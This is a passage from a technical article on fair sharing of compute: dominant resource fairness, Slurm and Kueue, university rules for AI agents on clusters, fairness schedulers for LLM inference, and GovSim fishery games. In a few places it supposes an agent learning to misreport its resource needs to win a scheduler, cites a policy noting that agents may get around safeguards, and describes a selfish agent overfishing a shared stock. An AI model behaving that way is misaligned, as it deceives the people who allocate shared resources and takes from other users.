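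A rule is strategy-proof if no user gains by misreporting its needs. Suppose a user lies and everyone's dominant share changes from x to x′. If x′ is no larger than x, the liar gets at most x′ of its true dominant resource, which is no more than it got by telling the truth. If x′ is larger, the other users get more of every resource, including the one that was fully used when everyone told the truth. This leaves less of that resource for the liar, who needs it for every task.

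For example, if A claimed 2 CPUs per task instead of 1, its need for CPU would look as large as its need for memory. The CPU total in the formula would rise to 2 and x would fall to ½. A would get 9 GB, enough for 2.25 tasks instead of three.

A rule from economics, competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, fails this last test. It gives every user an equal share of every resource and lets them trade in a perfectly competitive market. In the example, A ends up with 91 percent of the memory and B with 55 percent of the CPUs, and both resources are fully used. But if B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, B's CPU share rises to 60 percent and A's memory share falls to 80 percent. Under DRF, B would still get two tasks after telling the same lie.

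### How people gamed simpler rules

In their talk, Ghodsi and colleagues give two real cases of people cheating a scheduler. A cloud provider had separate quotas for map slots, which process pieces of a data set, and reduce slots, which combine the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran map work in reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for instance 80 percent of the time. Users reached the target with busy loops, which occupy a processor without doing useful work.

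The talk doesn't include the companies' names or how much computation the users gained, so the cases show only that such gaming happens. In both cases, the rule depended on something users could easily fake. The busy loops also resemble the pointless requests an organisation could, in principle, send to raise its ramp limit. DRF removes the reward for such waste if the scheduler measures what tasks really use, because wasted processor time then raises a user's dominant share and delays its next task.

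If a scheduler tries only to keep the hardware busy, a user can gain from a different lie. In a hypothetical example from the talk, two users share 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, and each of their tasks needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. One user claims to need 2 CPUs per task. Its tasks now seem to make better use of the cluster, so the scheduler gives it nearly everything. An agent that writes its own job requests could learn to do the same, even if its owner never asked it to cheat.

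### DRF applied to an API limit

The same calculation works for an API's separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. In this hypothetical example, two groups of agents share the limits in the table. Readers go through long documents and write short notes, while writers turn short instructions into long drafts.

| Resource | Limit per minute | One reader call | One writer call |
|---|---|---|---|
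| Requests | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Input tokens | 2,000,000 | 10,000 (0.5%) | 2,000 (0.1%) |
| Output tokens | 400,000 | 500 (0.125%) | 2,000 (0.5%) |

The readers' dominant resource is input tokens and the writers' is output tokens. Each call uses 0.5 percent of its group's dominant resource, so equal dominant shares mean equal numbers of calls. DRF gives each group 160 calls a minute. Together, the groups use 320 requests, 1.92 million input tokens and all 400,000 output tokens.

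An equal split of every limit would give each group 500 requests, 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. The readers would run out of input tokens after 100 calls, with 150,000 output tokens unused. The writers would run out of output tokens after 100 calls, with 800,000 input tokens unused. DRF gives each group 60 more calls by using these leftovers. If both groups were readers, neither could use the other's leftovers, and DRF would also give each group 100 calls.

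An organisation that wanted this division would have to build it into its own scheduler, using estimates of each answer's length.

### Changing proportions and indivisible tasks

DRF assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions. An agent's proportions can change from one call to the next, and caching can change them for a whole group. Suppose the readers start getting 80 percent of their input from a cache that doesn't count toward the limit. Each reader call then counts for 2,000 input tokens, so output becomes the readers' dominant resource too. DRF now gives each group half the output, enough for 400 reader calls and 100 writer calls a minute. The writers lose 60 calls a minute because the readers have become more efficient, although the writers still get as much as they would under an equal split.

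A user's allocation under DRF can also change abruptly when its need for a resource goes from none to a tiny amount. Parkes and colleagues give an abstract example that could easily arise on a GPU cluster. One user's tasks need CPUs and a tiny fraction of a GPU, and two other users' tasks need GPUs and a tiny fraction of a CPU. DRF gives the first user about half of the CPUs and each of the others about half of the GPUs, then stops because all the GPUs are allocated. If the first user needed no GPU, a second round of allocation would give it the other half of the CPUs.

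Tasks that can't be split cause a more serious problem. The theory allows a user to run 2.25 tasks, but a training job that needs eight GPUs usually can't do a quarter of its work on two. If a cluster has room for only one such job and two users each want to run one, either one user envies the other or the GPUs sit idle. Parkes and colleagues therefore use a weaker form of envy-freeness, in which a user may envy another by at most one task's worth of resources. They prove that no rule can be both Pareto-efficient and strategy-proof while also satisfying either this weaker condition or the sharing incentive.

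Their own rule, SequentialMinMax, gives up strategy-proofness and keeps the other three properties, though envy-freeness only in its weaker form. At each step, it starts the task that keeps the largest share held by any user as small as possible. DRF's scheduler compares users' shares before the next task is started, whereas SequentialMinMax compares what they would be afterwards. The difference matters when one user's tasks are much larger than another's.

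DRF also treats a cluster as one computer. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) divides the 9 CPUs and 18 GB between two machines, one with 1 CPU and 14 GB and the other with 8 CPUs and 4 GB. The first machine has enough CPUs for only one of A's tasks, and the second has enough memory for only one, so A can run at most two tasks instead of the three that DRF allocates. The paper extends DRF to clusters with different kinds of machines. The extended rule keeps envy-freeness, Pareto efficiency and strategy-proofness, but guarantees the sharing incentive only in a weaker sense.

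### Fair shares and total output

Equal dominant shares can lead to low total output. Parkes and colleagues measure output by adding up the dominant shares that users can use. Suppose 100 users share CPUs and memory. One needs only CPUs, one needs only memory, and the other 98 need equal fractions of both. Giving all the CPUs to the first user and all the memory to the second would produce a total of 2. Under DRF, each user gets 1/99 of its dominant resource, for a total of about 1.01.

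With m resources and enough users, DRF's total can fall to roughly 1/m of the maximum. Parkes and colleagues prove that any rule with even one of three properties (the sharing incentive, envy-freeness or strategy-proofness) has the same worst case, so an organisation can't avoid it by switching to another rule with DRF's guarantees.

The worst case occurs only with an unusual mix of users, though. In the original API illustration, the largest possible total is about 326 calls a minute, only six more than under DRF. The measure also treats equal dominant shares as equally valuable, so a hundred GPUs training an important model count the same as a hundred repeating a failed experiment. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), which proposes changing prices for machine-learning hardware inside an organisation, argues that a rule has to account for such differences in value. Prices can do that, but only if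 teams have limited budgets and judge their own work honestly.

### One owner posing as several users

The proof that DRF is strategy-proof assumes that the list of users is correct. If the readers in the API illustration register as two users with identical needs, their total rises from 160 to 182 calls a minute, and the writers' total falls from 160 to 91. If the readers register as ten users, they get 196 calls a minute and the writers get 20. Max-min fairness for a single resource has the same weakness, since a user with nine accounts can take 90 percent of a resource it should share equally with one other user.

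This problem is worse with agents because an owner can start ten as easily as one. A scheduler that counts each agent as a user gives a larger share to owners who start more agents. The scheduler has to count each owner as one user instead and let owners divide their shares among their agents.

Users can also help each other by lying about their needs. Parkes and colleagues prove that no group of users can make every member strictly better off by lying. But when some users don't need every resource, one member can sometimes help another without reducing its own share. In their example with five users, one overstates its needs so that a rival's allocation stops early. Its own share stays at a third while its partner's rises from a half to two thirds, so someone who owned both accounts would gain overall.

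Stoica and Ghodsi (2018) say in a university lecture, *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters*, that DRF had become the standard scheduling rule in Hadoop and in Mesos, another cluster manager, which Twitter ran on roughly 10,000 machines. Most organisations already group users into departments and teams, and Stoica and Ghodsi warn that combining DRF with such hierarchies can leave resources idle or starve some users. In their example, an organisation promises half its cluster to an analysis team and half to a development department. The department splits its half equally between testing, which needs only one of two resources, and quality assurance, which needs only the other. If the scheduler ignores the department and looks only at the three teams, analysis gets two thirds of both resources, and the department gets a third of each instead of the promised half. Stoica and Ghodsi point to a hierarchical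 version of DRF that enforces the guarantee at every level.

### Demand that changes over time

Max-min fairness and DRF normally allocate resources based only on current demand. Suppose two teams have equal rights to 10 GPUs. Team A wants all 10 every weekday, and team B wants all 10 only on Friday. If the scheduler applies max-min fairness separately each day, A gets all 10 GPUs from Monday to Thursday and 5 on Friday. B gets only 5 GPU-days that week, even though A used B's half on the other four days.

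*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of max-min fairness that accounts for past use. Users donate the resources they don't need and earn credits when others borrow them. Borrowing uses up credits, so a user that has lent a lot can borrow more later. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that one setting of Karma matches an existing rule that raises the lowest total any user has received so far. On Friday, this rule would give B all 10 GPUs, because A has already had 40 GPU-days and B none.

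| Rule | A's GPU-days | B's GPU-days | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team always keeps 5 GPUs | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Max-min fairness each day | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Karma at that setting | 40 | 10 | 0 |

Gaming is harder to rule out when an allocation rule accounts for past use, because a team might hide some of its needs today to get priority tomorrow. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues show that dynamic rules based on max-min fairness fail to guarantee users' entitlements, strategy-proofness or both. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) reports that a version of DRF that accounts for past allocations stays Pareto-efficient and envy-free but isn't strategy-proof, although users can gain only a limited amount by lying. *Credit Fairness* reports that nobody has published a formal analysis of Karma's other settings and that their resistance to lying over time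 is an open question.

### Past use in Slurm and borrowing in Kubernetes

Slurm, a scheduler that many universities use for their clusters, has a simpler kind of memory. It compares each group's promised share of the cluster, S, with its fraction of recent use, U. Older use counts for less, and by default its weight halves every week. Slurm's classic formula turns the comparison into a priority factor,

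F = 2^(−U/S).

A group that has used exactly its share gets a factor of 0.5. If two groups each have a half share and one accounts for 80 percent of recent use, that group's factor is about 0.33 and the other's is about 0.76. By default, newer versions of Slurm rank groups by a related comparison of shares with use. Administrators can combine the result with other factors, such as how long a job has waited.

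Slurm also combines GPU, CPU and memory use into one number. Administrators can give each resource a weight, and Slurm normally adds up the weighted amounts, much as asset fairness does. They can instead have Slurm count mainly the largest weighted amount on each machine, which is closer to a dominant share.

Kueue is one of several add-on schedulers for shared GPUs on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It gives each team a quota and lets teams in the same group borrow what others aren't using. If administrators allow it, Kueue can stop borrowers' jobs when the lender needs its quota back. It can also share the borrowed resources using a form of DRF that compares the largest fraction of any resource each team has borrowed.

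In the example with 10 GPUs, quotas of 5 with borrowing would give the same result as daily max-min fairness. B would get its 5 GPUs back promptly on Friday but nothing extra for lending them for four days. Slurm's fair share would put B's jobs at the front of the queue, so B could get all 10. But it only determines which job starts next. If A had started a three-day job on Thursday evening and the administrators didn't allow interruptions, B would have to wait until Sunday.

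Job length therefore matters as much as the formula. Agents that run five-minute tests free up GPUs constantly, so a priority queue can correct an imbalance within minutes. Long training runs need either time limits or interruptions, and an interrupted job loses any work since its last save.

### Computing centres' rules for agents

A scheduler can share out only the machines it controls, which don't include the few login nodes where everyone edits files and submits jobs. An agent can slow these down without requesting a GPU. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start coding assistants on a compute node assigned by Slurm, never on a login node. Purdue University's *Using AI Agents on Negishi* allows agents on login nodes, but the university's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* rules out heavy computation there. Clemson's rule is easier to enforce because it doesn't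 depend on anyone predicting what an agent will do. However, it means an agent occupies part of a compute node even while waiting for the model to answer.

The centres disagree more about whether agents may submit jobs. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* prohibits agents from submitting jobs independently, running unattended or starting subagents. Users may let an agent execute commands that they have reviewed and approved, with some restrictions. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* explains that agents may behave unpredictably and get around safeguards, and it doesn't accept prompt instructions as a substitute for human oversight.

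Other centres are more permissive. The University of Southern California's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), updated in July, describes agents that write and submit Slurm jobs as an essential part of research. The university allows these agents but puts them behind a safety layer, because thousands of people share its file systems and a handful of login nodes. *AI Agents on HPC*, from Aalto University in Finland, reports that some users already have agents monitor Slurm and manage their jobs, and encourages them to do so responsibly. NERSC, a US government computing centre, permits agents that work under a user's direction and holds that user responsible for the resources they consume.

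Purdue also holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, as if they had typed the commands themselves. When a cluster tracks use by account, this also helps fair sharing, because a researcher with twenty agents still counts as one user. Arizona's ban on subagents limits the number of agents more directly, but it also excludes work that would have stayed within the researcher's share.

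Some restrictions are unrelated to scarcity. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, prohibits AI tools on its cluster that send prompts or data to outside servers, which excludes most agents that use a commercial API. Harvard doesn't allow personal accounts or API keys for work on its cluster, according to the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, and researchers have to use the university's own access to Claude or ChatGPT.

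## Fairness between agents on a shared inference server

When an organisation runs a model on its own GPUs, the cluster's scheduler usually assigns those GPUs to an inference server, a program that keeps the model loaded and answers calls from many agents. The scheduler treats the server as a single long-running job. The agents' calls compete for processing time and memory inside the server, so it needs its own rule for sharing them.

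### How model calls compete

An inference server handles each call in two phases. During prefill, the model reads the prompt and produces the first token of its answer. It can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the speed of this phase depends mainly on how fast the GPU calculates. During decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The server keeps intermediate results in GPU memory, in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. The cache grows with every token, and the GPU normally reads all of it to produce the next token.

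Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) calculate in *SAGA* that one of these caches takes up about 10.7 GB for a 32,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each copy of the model on four 80 GB GPUs. If the model itself takes up 140 GB, that leaves 180 GB, enough for at most 16 such conversations.

A decode step for one call leaves much of the GPU idle, so servers process many calls together as a batch. Under continuous batching, the server removes finished calls after a decode step and admits waiting ones if their caches fit in memory. All calls in the batch advance together, so one long conversation delays the next token for every call. It also takes up memory that the server could have used to admit another call. Lee and colleagues ran batches of 32 calls and lengthened each conversation from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each decode step then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long on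 two models, but only 1.1 times as long on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which compresses its cache.

Agents make this harder because they pause between calls to run tools. If the server keeps an agent's cache during the pause, the memory holding it sits idle. If the server discards the cache, it must reprocess the conversation when the agent returns. On a 32-GPU cluster running coding agents, Guo and colleagues found that an older version of vLLM, a widely used inference server, spent 38 percent of the time rebuilding discarded caches. Crowding can therefore reduce total useful work, but only until some agents leave, because it does no lasting damage to the memory.

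### Equal token counts and unequal use

API limits and prices count tokens, but two calls with the same number of tokens can make very different demands on the server. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, measure a call by how much cache it occupies and for how long. If the prompt has p tokens, the cache holds p + i tokens after the model has written i tokens of its answer. Adding this up over an answer of d tokens gives approximately

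pd + d²/2.

The table applies the formula to two calls of 10,200 tokens each.

| | Long prompt, short answer | Short prompt, long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 10,000 | 200 |
| Answer tokens | 200 | 10,000 |
| Count with answer tokens weighted double | 10,400 | 20,200 |
| Cache occupied over time | 2 million | 52 million |

The second call occupies about 26 times as much memory over time, but even its weighted count is only twice as high. The formula has its own bias because it ignores the computation needed to read the prompt, which is far greater for the first call. It also omits the time an agent's cache stays in memory during a tool call, when the agent uses no tokens.

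Dominant resource fairness could treat compute and memory as separate resources, but it depends on knowing in advance how much of each a task will use. That usage varies with the length of the answer, which is unknown until the answer is complete.

### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by charging for tokens as the server processes them. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps one counter per client. An input token adds w_p to the counter and an output token adds w_q, which is normally larger because the model has to write output one token at a time. The scheduler works as follows:

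1. When the batch has room, it finds the waiting client with the lowest counter and admits that client's oldest request.
2. It adds the cost of the request's input to the counter immediately, then repeats step 1 until the next request doesn't fit.
3. After each decode step, it adds the cost of the new output tokens to their clients' counters.

When an idle client returns, VTC raises its counter to the lowest one among the clients already waiting, if its own is lower. Without this rule, the client would come back with a very low counter and take over the server until it caught up. In the earlier example of two teams sharing 10 GPUs, a rule like this would give team B nothing extra on Friday for having left its half to team A all week.

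Suppose w_p is 1, w_q is 2, and clients A and B have counters of 5,000 and 3,000. B's next two requests have 1,500 input tokens each. The first raises B's counter to 4,500, which is still below A's, so the scheduler admits the second as well. If both answers then run to thousands of tokens, B's counter rises far above A's, because VTC never interrupts a request once it has started.

The possible lead is limited by how much fits in the batch. Let L be the longest allowed input, M the number of tokens the batch can hold, and U the larger of w_p·L and w_q·M. Sheng and colleagues prove that the counters of waiting clients never differ by more than U. The service a client receives over a period is the increase in its counter, so the gap at the start and the gap at the end can add up to at most 2U. For any two clients that have requests waiting throughout the period,

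|service to one − service to the other| ≤ 2 · max(w_p·L, w_q·M).

With room for 10,000 tokens and these weights, the difference can't exceed 40,000 weighted tokens, however long the clients compete. Sheng and colleagues also prove that a scheduler that fills free memory whenever it can and never interrupts requests can't guarantee a difference below w_q·M, which is 20,000 here.

Unlike a fixed cap on requests per minute, VTC lets a busy client use the whole server when no other client is waiting. But it guarantees little about speed. A client with no requests waiting or running waits at most 2(n − 1)U/a for its next request to start, where n is the number of clients and a is the server's lowest processing rate. With ten clients, a U of 20,000 and a rate of 2,000 weighted tokens a second, that limit is three minutes. An agent that makes 50 calls in a row could, at worst, wait that long for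 each one.

Later schedulers changed VTC's measure of usage and its goal. DLPM, according to Lee and colleagues, still balances token counts but also favours requests whose prompts the server has partly cached. Justitia counts memory use over time instead of tokens, and aims for fair finishing times rather than equal service at every moment. If two agents each need the whole server for 100 seconds and share it equally, both finish at 200 seconds. If they take turns, one finishes at 100 seconds and the other still finishes at 200.

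The Justitia scheduler estimates the order in which agents would finish under fair sharing and serves them in that order. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the average completion time was 57.5 percent lower than under VTC, and only 8 percent of agents finished later, by less than 10 percent on average. The scheduler has to predict each agent's total resource use when it arrives, using a small neural network for each type of agent, trained on 100 earlier runs. This suits a company that runs the same few workflows every day better than it suits open-ended coding agents.

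### Token pools and service debt

*Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) proposes a system that decides which requests to admit to the server. A token pool divides a group of GPUs into entitlements, each with an allowance for token throughput, KV cache and the number of simultaneous requests. A user with a few very long conversations can therefore reach the cache allowance while still well below the throughput allowance.

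Each entitlement belongs to a service class. Dedicated and guaranteed users always keep their allowance. Elastic users may temporarily get less than theirs, spot users get only what is left over, and the system may stop preemptible users' requests entirely. When the pool is full, the system refuses requests whose priority is too low and returns a 429 error with a suggested waiting time.

Elastic users who get less than their allowance build up a debt that raises their priority. If λ is a user's entitled throughput and λ̂ is what the user receives, the current shortfall is g = (λ − λ̂)/λ. The system updates the debt d by

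new d = γ · old d + (1 − γ) · g,

and multiplies the user's priority by 1 + 4d. Cunningham's second experiment sets γ to 0.7. A user entitled to 100 tokens a second who receives only 40 has a shortfall of 0.6, so the debt rises from 0 to 0.18, then 0.31, then 0.39, and approaches 0.6. At that level the user's priority is 3.4 times as high as it would be without debt. Once the user gets the full allowance again, the debt shrinks by 30 percent with each update.

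In the overload test, a single server could handle 16 simultaneous requests. A guaranteed user needed 6 places and a spot user needed 10. After 30 seconds, a second guaranteed user arrived and needed another 6, raising demand to 22. With token pools, the system refused 47 percent of the spot user's requests during the overload, which let 99 percent of the guaranteed users' requests receive their first token in under 1.2 seconds. Without token pools, a queue of 34 requests built up and the 99th percentile time to first token rose to more than 19 seconds.

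The comparison is weak because the alternative admitted every request. A simple cap on the spot user would also have kept the queue short. Cunningham concedes that fixed limits could look similar under steady conditions but argues that they fail when capacity changes. His second experiment halves the capacity to 8 places while a coding assistant and a batch job, both elastic, are each entitled to 5. The assistant's response target is half a second and the batch job's is 30 seconds, which gives the assistant 4.6 times the priority. The system refused 317 of the batch job's requests because their priority was too low, and none of the assistant's for that reason.

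Debt made little difference to that ranking. The batch job's priority rose about fourfold, but the assistant was also getting less than its entitlement and built up debt, so its priority was still 3.9 times the batch job's, down from 4.6. The response target mattered much more. If owners could set their own targets, the owner of a batch job could falsely claim that it needs answers in half a second, so an administrator would have to approve the targets or charge for tight ones.

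### Measuring an agent's slowdown

None of these measures directly shows how much other agents lengthen an agent's task. Lee and colleagues propose slowdown, the time an agent's model calls take on the shared server, including waiting, divided by the time they would take if the agent had the server to itself. It excludes time spent on tool calls. Because slowdown covers all of an agent's model calls, it captures small delays that add up over a task, whatever their cause.

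Every agent slows down on a busy server, so a high slowdown isn't necessarily unfair. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalised slowdown, which compares an agent's time with the time it would have taken with an equal share of the server. In the table, an agent's calls would take 10 minutes if it ran alone, and a constant number of agents compete for a single GPU.

| Competing agents | Time under equal division | Actual time | Slowdown | Normalised slowdown |
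|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 | 2 |

The second and fourth agents take equally long, but only the fourth has been treated unfairly. A value of 1 is also a fairly modest standard, because it is based on four agents each running at a quarter of full speed. Batching usually lets them run faster than that, so every agent on a server can score below 1 at once.

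Both measures give more weight to a delay when the task is short. A one-minute wait doubles the time of a one-minute task but adds less than 2 percent to an hour-long one. The scheduler can calculate both measures without predicting what an agent will do next, because it only needs to estimate how long the completed work would have taken with no other agents on the server. Lee and colleagues base this estimate on speeds measured in advance, and their estimates were off by at most 4.2 percent in tests on two models.

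### Keeping caches between calls

Lee and colleagues used this measure to test the effect of keeping agents' caches on the server during tool calls. They replayed 100 recorded sessions of GitHub's coding agent, 18 at a time, on one GPU. Compared with serving requests in order of arrival, keeping the caches reduced the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7.

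The typical agent benefited because its conversation was still in memory when it returned from a tool call. Agents without a place in memory had to wait through several rounds of other agents' calls and pauses. If ten agents were competing throughout, a normalised slowdown of 10.7 would mean that a task took 107 times as long as it would have alone. With 100 sessions, the 99th percentile depends on one or two agents, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But the pattern recurred with Continuum, a published scheduler that keeps caches for a limited time. As Lee and colleagues ran more agents at once, Continuum's throughput reached 1.5 times that of first-come, first-served on one set of recordings and 3.5 times on another. Its 99th-percentile normalised slowdown also rose, from about 3 to more than 20 on both sets.

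The server can make room by moving idle caches to the computer's ordinary memory, but Guo and colleagues estimate that moving a 10.7 GB cache out and back takes about 0.86 seconds. Half of all code-execution calls finish within 0.18 seconds, so moving the cache would usually take longer than the pause. But one in a hundred calls takes 28 seconds or more, and the length of a pause isn't known in advance.

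### Duru

Lee and colleagues' system, Duru, gives priority to the agents with the highest normalised slowdown. It applies this order both when a router assigns agents to GPUs and when each GPU chooses its next requests. An agent that doesn't fit in memory normally has to wait, but once its normalised slowdown reaches 1, Duru admits it anyway and makes room by pausing others that are running tools. A lower threshold would admit waiting agents sooner, but the server could then spend so much time rebuilding caches that all agents would slow down.

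The tests of Duru covered 15 combinations of three models, three sets of recorded agent sessions and two kinds of GPU, the NVIDIA H100 and the AMD MI300X. The agents' caches needed 1.2 to 1.5 times the available GPU memory. The baseline was NVIDIA's Dynamo router with ThunderAgent, an admission policy for agents. Compared with this baseline, Duru reduced the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown by 44.4 percent on average and by 79.5 percent at best. Its throughput ranged from 91.8 to 127.4 percent of the baseline's.

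Duru made fairness worse in one of the 15 combinations, the Qwen model on H100s with the GitHub sessions. Those sessions add a lot of new input, and processing it slows down other agents' answers on the same GPU. Reordering the queue shortens waiting but can't prevent this slowdown.

Another test replayed 48 hours of GitHub traffic in a simulator that added GPUs when agents slowed down too much. Duru completed 97.4 percent of tasks within five times their standalone time, using 76 GPUs on average. Dynamo completed 93.4 percent with 89 GPUs. The simulator couldn't move caches to ordinary memory, which the tests on real hardware allowed, so the saving of 13 GPUs may not carry over to a real data centre.

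### What SAGA and FairInference equalise

Two other systems from 2026 protect agents from each other but measure fairness differently from Duru.

| System | What it tries to equalise | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VTC | Weighted tokens served to waiting clients | Nothing |
| FairInference | Each token's delay compared with a private share of the server | Speed on a private share |
| SAGA | Customers' chances of finishing tasks by their deadlines | Work remaining in each task |
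| Duru | Time taken compared with an equal division | Standalone time of completed work |

*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes FairInference, a system meant to guarantee that clients using less than their fair share receive each token at most δ seconds later than they would with their own 1/N of the server. N is the number of clients, and an administrator chooses δ.

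To keep this promise, FairInference reserves part of the cache for each client. In one test, four clients shared a cache of 320,000 tokens, or 80,000 each. With δ at one second, the server could discard only as much of a client's cache as it could rebuild in 0.8 seconds, so it reserved about 69,000 tokens for each client. With δ at five seconds, it reserved about 20,000. One client repeatedly used prompts totalling 50,000 tokens, which fit in the larger reservation but not in the smaller one. Its 99th-percentile wait for a first token was 65 milliseconds with the larger reservation and 379 with the smaller one, which was about the same as under VTC.

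The difference between FairInference and VTC was much larger when seven ordinary clients shared a GPU with one that kept requesting 6,000-token answers. With δ at one second, the ordinary clients' 99th-percentile wait was 1.15 seconds under FairInference and 171 seconds under VTC. FairInference can evict the heavy client's running requests from memory, while VTC has to let them finish. This reduced the heavy client's throughput to about 595 output tokens a second, from 1,022 under VTC.

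Bali and colleagues tested only a small model on one GPU, and they kept the rate of new prompts low enough for the guarantee to be possible. The guarantee also applies to each response, not to a whole task, so an agent that makes 50 calls one after another with a δ of one second could be delayed by 50 seconds in total.

SAGA allocates capacity based on whole tasks. For each customer, it divides the work remaining in each task by the time left until that task's deadline and adds up the results. Customers then get capacity in proportion to their scores. A customer with one task that needs 10 GPU-minutes and is due in 20 minutes scores 0.5. Another with three 10-GPU-minute tasks, all due in an hour, also scores 0.5, so the two get equal capacity. If the first customer could change its deadline to 10 minutes from now, its score would double and it would get two thirds of the capacity. As with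 response targets in a token pool, someone other than the customer has to check the deadlines.

In a test with ten simulated customers on 64 GPUs, SAGA finished 99.2 percent of tasks within 1.5 times their expected duration, compared with 67.3 percent for vLLM. Customers with few, short tasks gained the most, from 43.2 percent with vLLM to 98.7 percent with SAGA. SAGA also manages caches better than the version of vLLM used in the test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from caching and how much from the sharing rule. SAGA's throughput was about 30 percent lower than that of a scheduler designed to finish as many tasks as possible, so it suits agents with people waiting for them better than overnight jobs.

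SAGA also depends on predicting what agents will do. Without hints from the agents' software, it predicted the next step correctly 87 percent of the time, and tasks took 15.6 percent longer. Lee and colleagues object that an agent's remaining work is hard to predict because a failed step can lead to more reasoning and retries. Duru avoids this problem by using only past delays, but it can't detect when a task is about to miss its deadline.

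### Counting subagents under their root agent

Many agents can start subagents to work on parts of a task. As on a GPU cluster, counting each agent as a separate user gives a larger share to whoever starts more agents. If two agents share a GPU and the first starts nine subagents, its task gets 10/11 of the GPU.

Duru instead counts by root agent, the one that started the task. Under its equal-division standard, each of the two tasks is entitled to half of the GPU, so each of the first task's ten agents is entitled to 5 percent. Duru also gives each task a single slowdown score, so new subagents don't enter the queue as separate claimants.

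Subagents can still help a task use its existing share. Suppose two tasks share eight GPUs, so each is entitled to four. Under Duru's standard, one agent can use at most one GPU, so a task with a single agent leaves three of its four GPUs unused. It can use all four by running four agents at once. Any additional agents only divide the same four GPUs into smaller pieces.

However, a single score can hide a delay that holds up the whole task. Duru divides the total time a task's agents spend on the server by the total time they would need alone. Suppose ten subagents have equal amounts of work, nine run at full speed, and the tenth takes 11 times as long as it would alone. The task's slowdown is (9 × 1 + 11)/10 = 2. But if the root agent needs all ten results before it can continue, that part of the task takes 11 times as long.

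If the server counts usage only by root agent, an owner can still gain an advantage by starting ten separate tasks, each with its own root. To prevent this, the server also has to count by owner, which VTC can do by keeping one counter per owner.

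## Fishery games played by language-model agents

The schedulers in the last two sections limit what agents can take. Researchers have also tested whether language models limit their own use when nothing forces them to, mostly in games where several models share a simulated stock that regrows. A group might destroy its stock because its instructions make the agents selfish, because the agents can't foresee the effect of their harvest, or because they have no way to agree on who takes how much. Each cause needs a different remedy, but few of the experiments can distinguish between them.

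### How GovSim works

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known of these games, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery version, five copies of one model play fishers who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month has the same steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
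3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything again. Otherwise, the game ends after 12 months.

If the lake holds h tons, the group can catch h/2 without shrinking the stock, because the remaining half doubles back to h. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table shows what happens if all five agents try to catch the same amount every month and split whatever is left at the end.

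| Catch per agent | Lake at the start of each month | Empty in | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, … | Never | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Month 4 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40 | Month 3 | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | 100 | Month 1 | 20 tons |

One extra ton per agent costs the group two thirds of its total catch.

Piatti and colleagues measure how many months the stock survives and the share of runs that reach month 12. They also measure each agent's total catch, how equal the catches are, how often agents overfish, and efficiency, which is the group's catch as a fraction of the 600 tons it could have caught sustainably. Two other versions, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics. Models did worse in them, perhaps because agents must track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one.

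### What went wrong in 2024

Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid nudging agents toward greed or cooperation. They ran each model 15 times, five times on each of three versions of the game. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in eight runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. With eight other models, the resource never lasted 12 months and usually collapsed in the first or second. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

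Selfish instructions are unlikely to have caused these collapses, although a model could still be selfish by default. Piatti and colleagues tested such instructions separately by letting four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then adding a fifth whose only goal was its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs the newcomer overfished at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

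The researchers blame most failures on the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of greedy harvesting, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of commons with unequal power, interprets the results the same way. The researchers' evidence comes from four sets of 150 short problems about the game. A model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models, and even the best models chose one at most 30 percent of the time. This is only a correlation, though, and models that are better at arithmetic are probably better at negotiating too.

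When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for four of the stronger models, overuse rose by 22 percent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. The rise could reflect a lack of coordination, poor forecasting, or both, because discussion lets agents agree on a limit and also lets an agent that has worked out the sustainable level tell the others.

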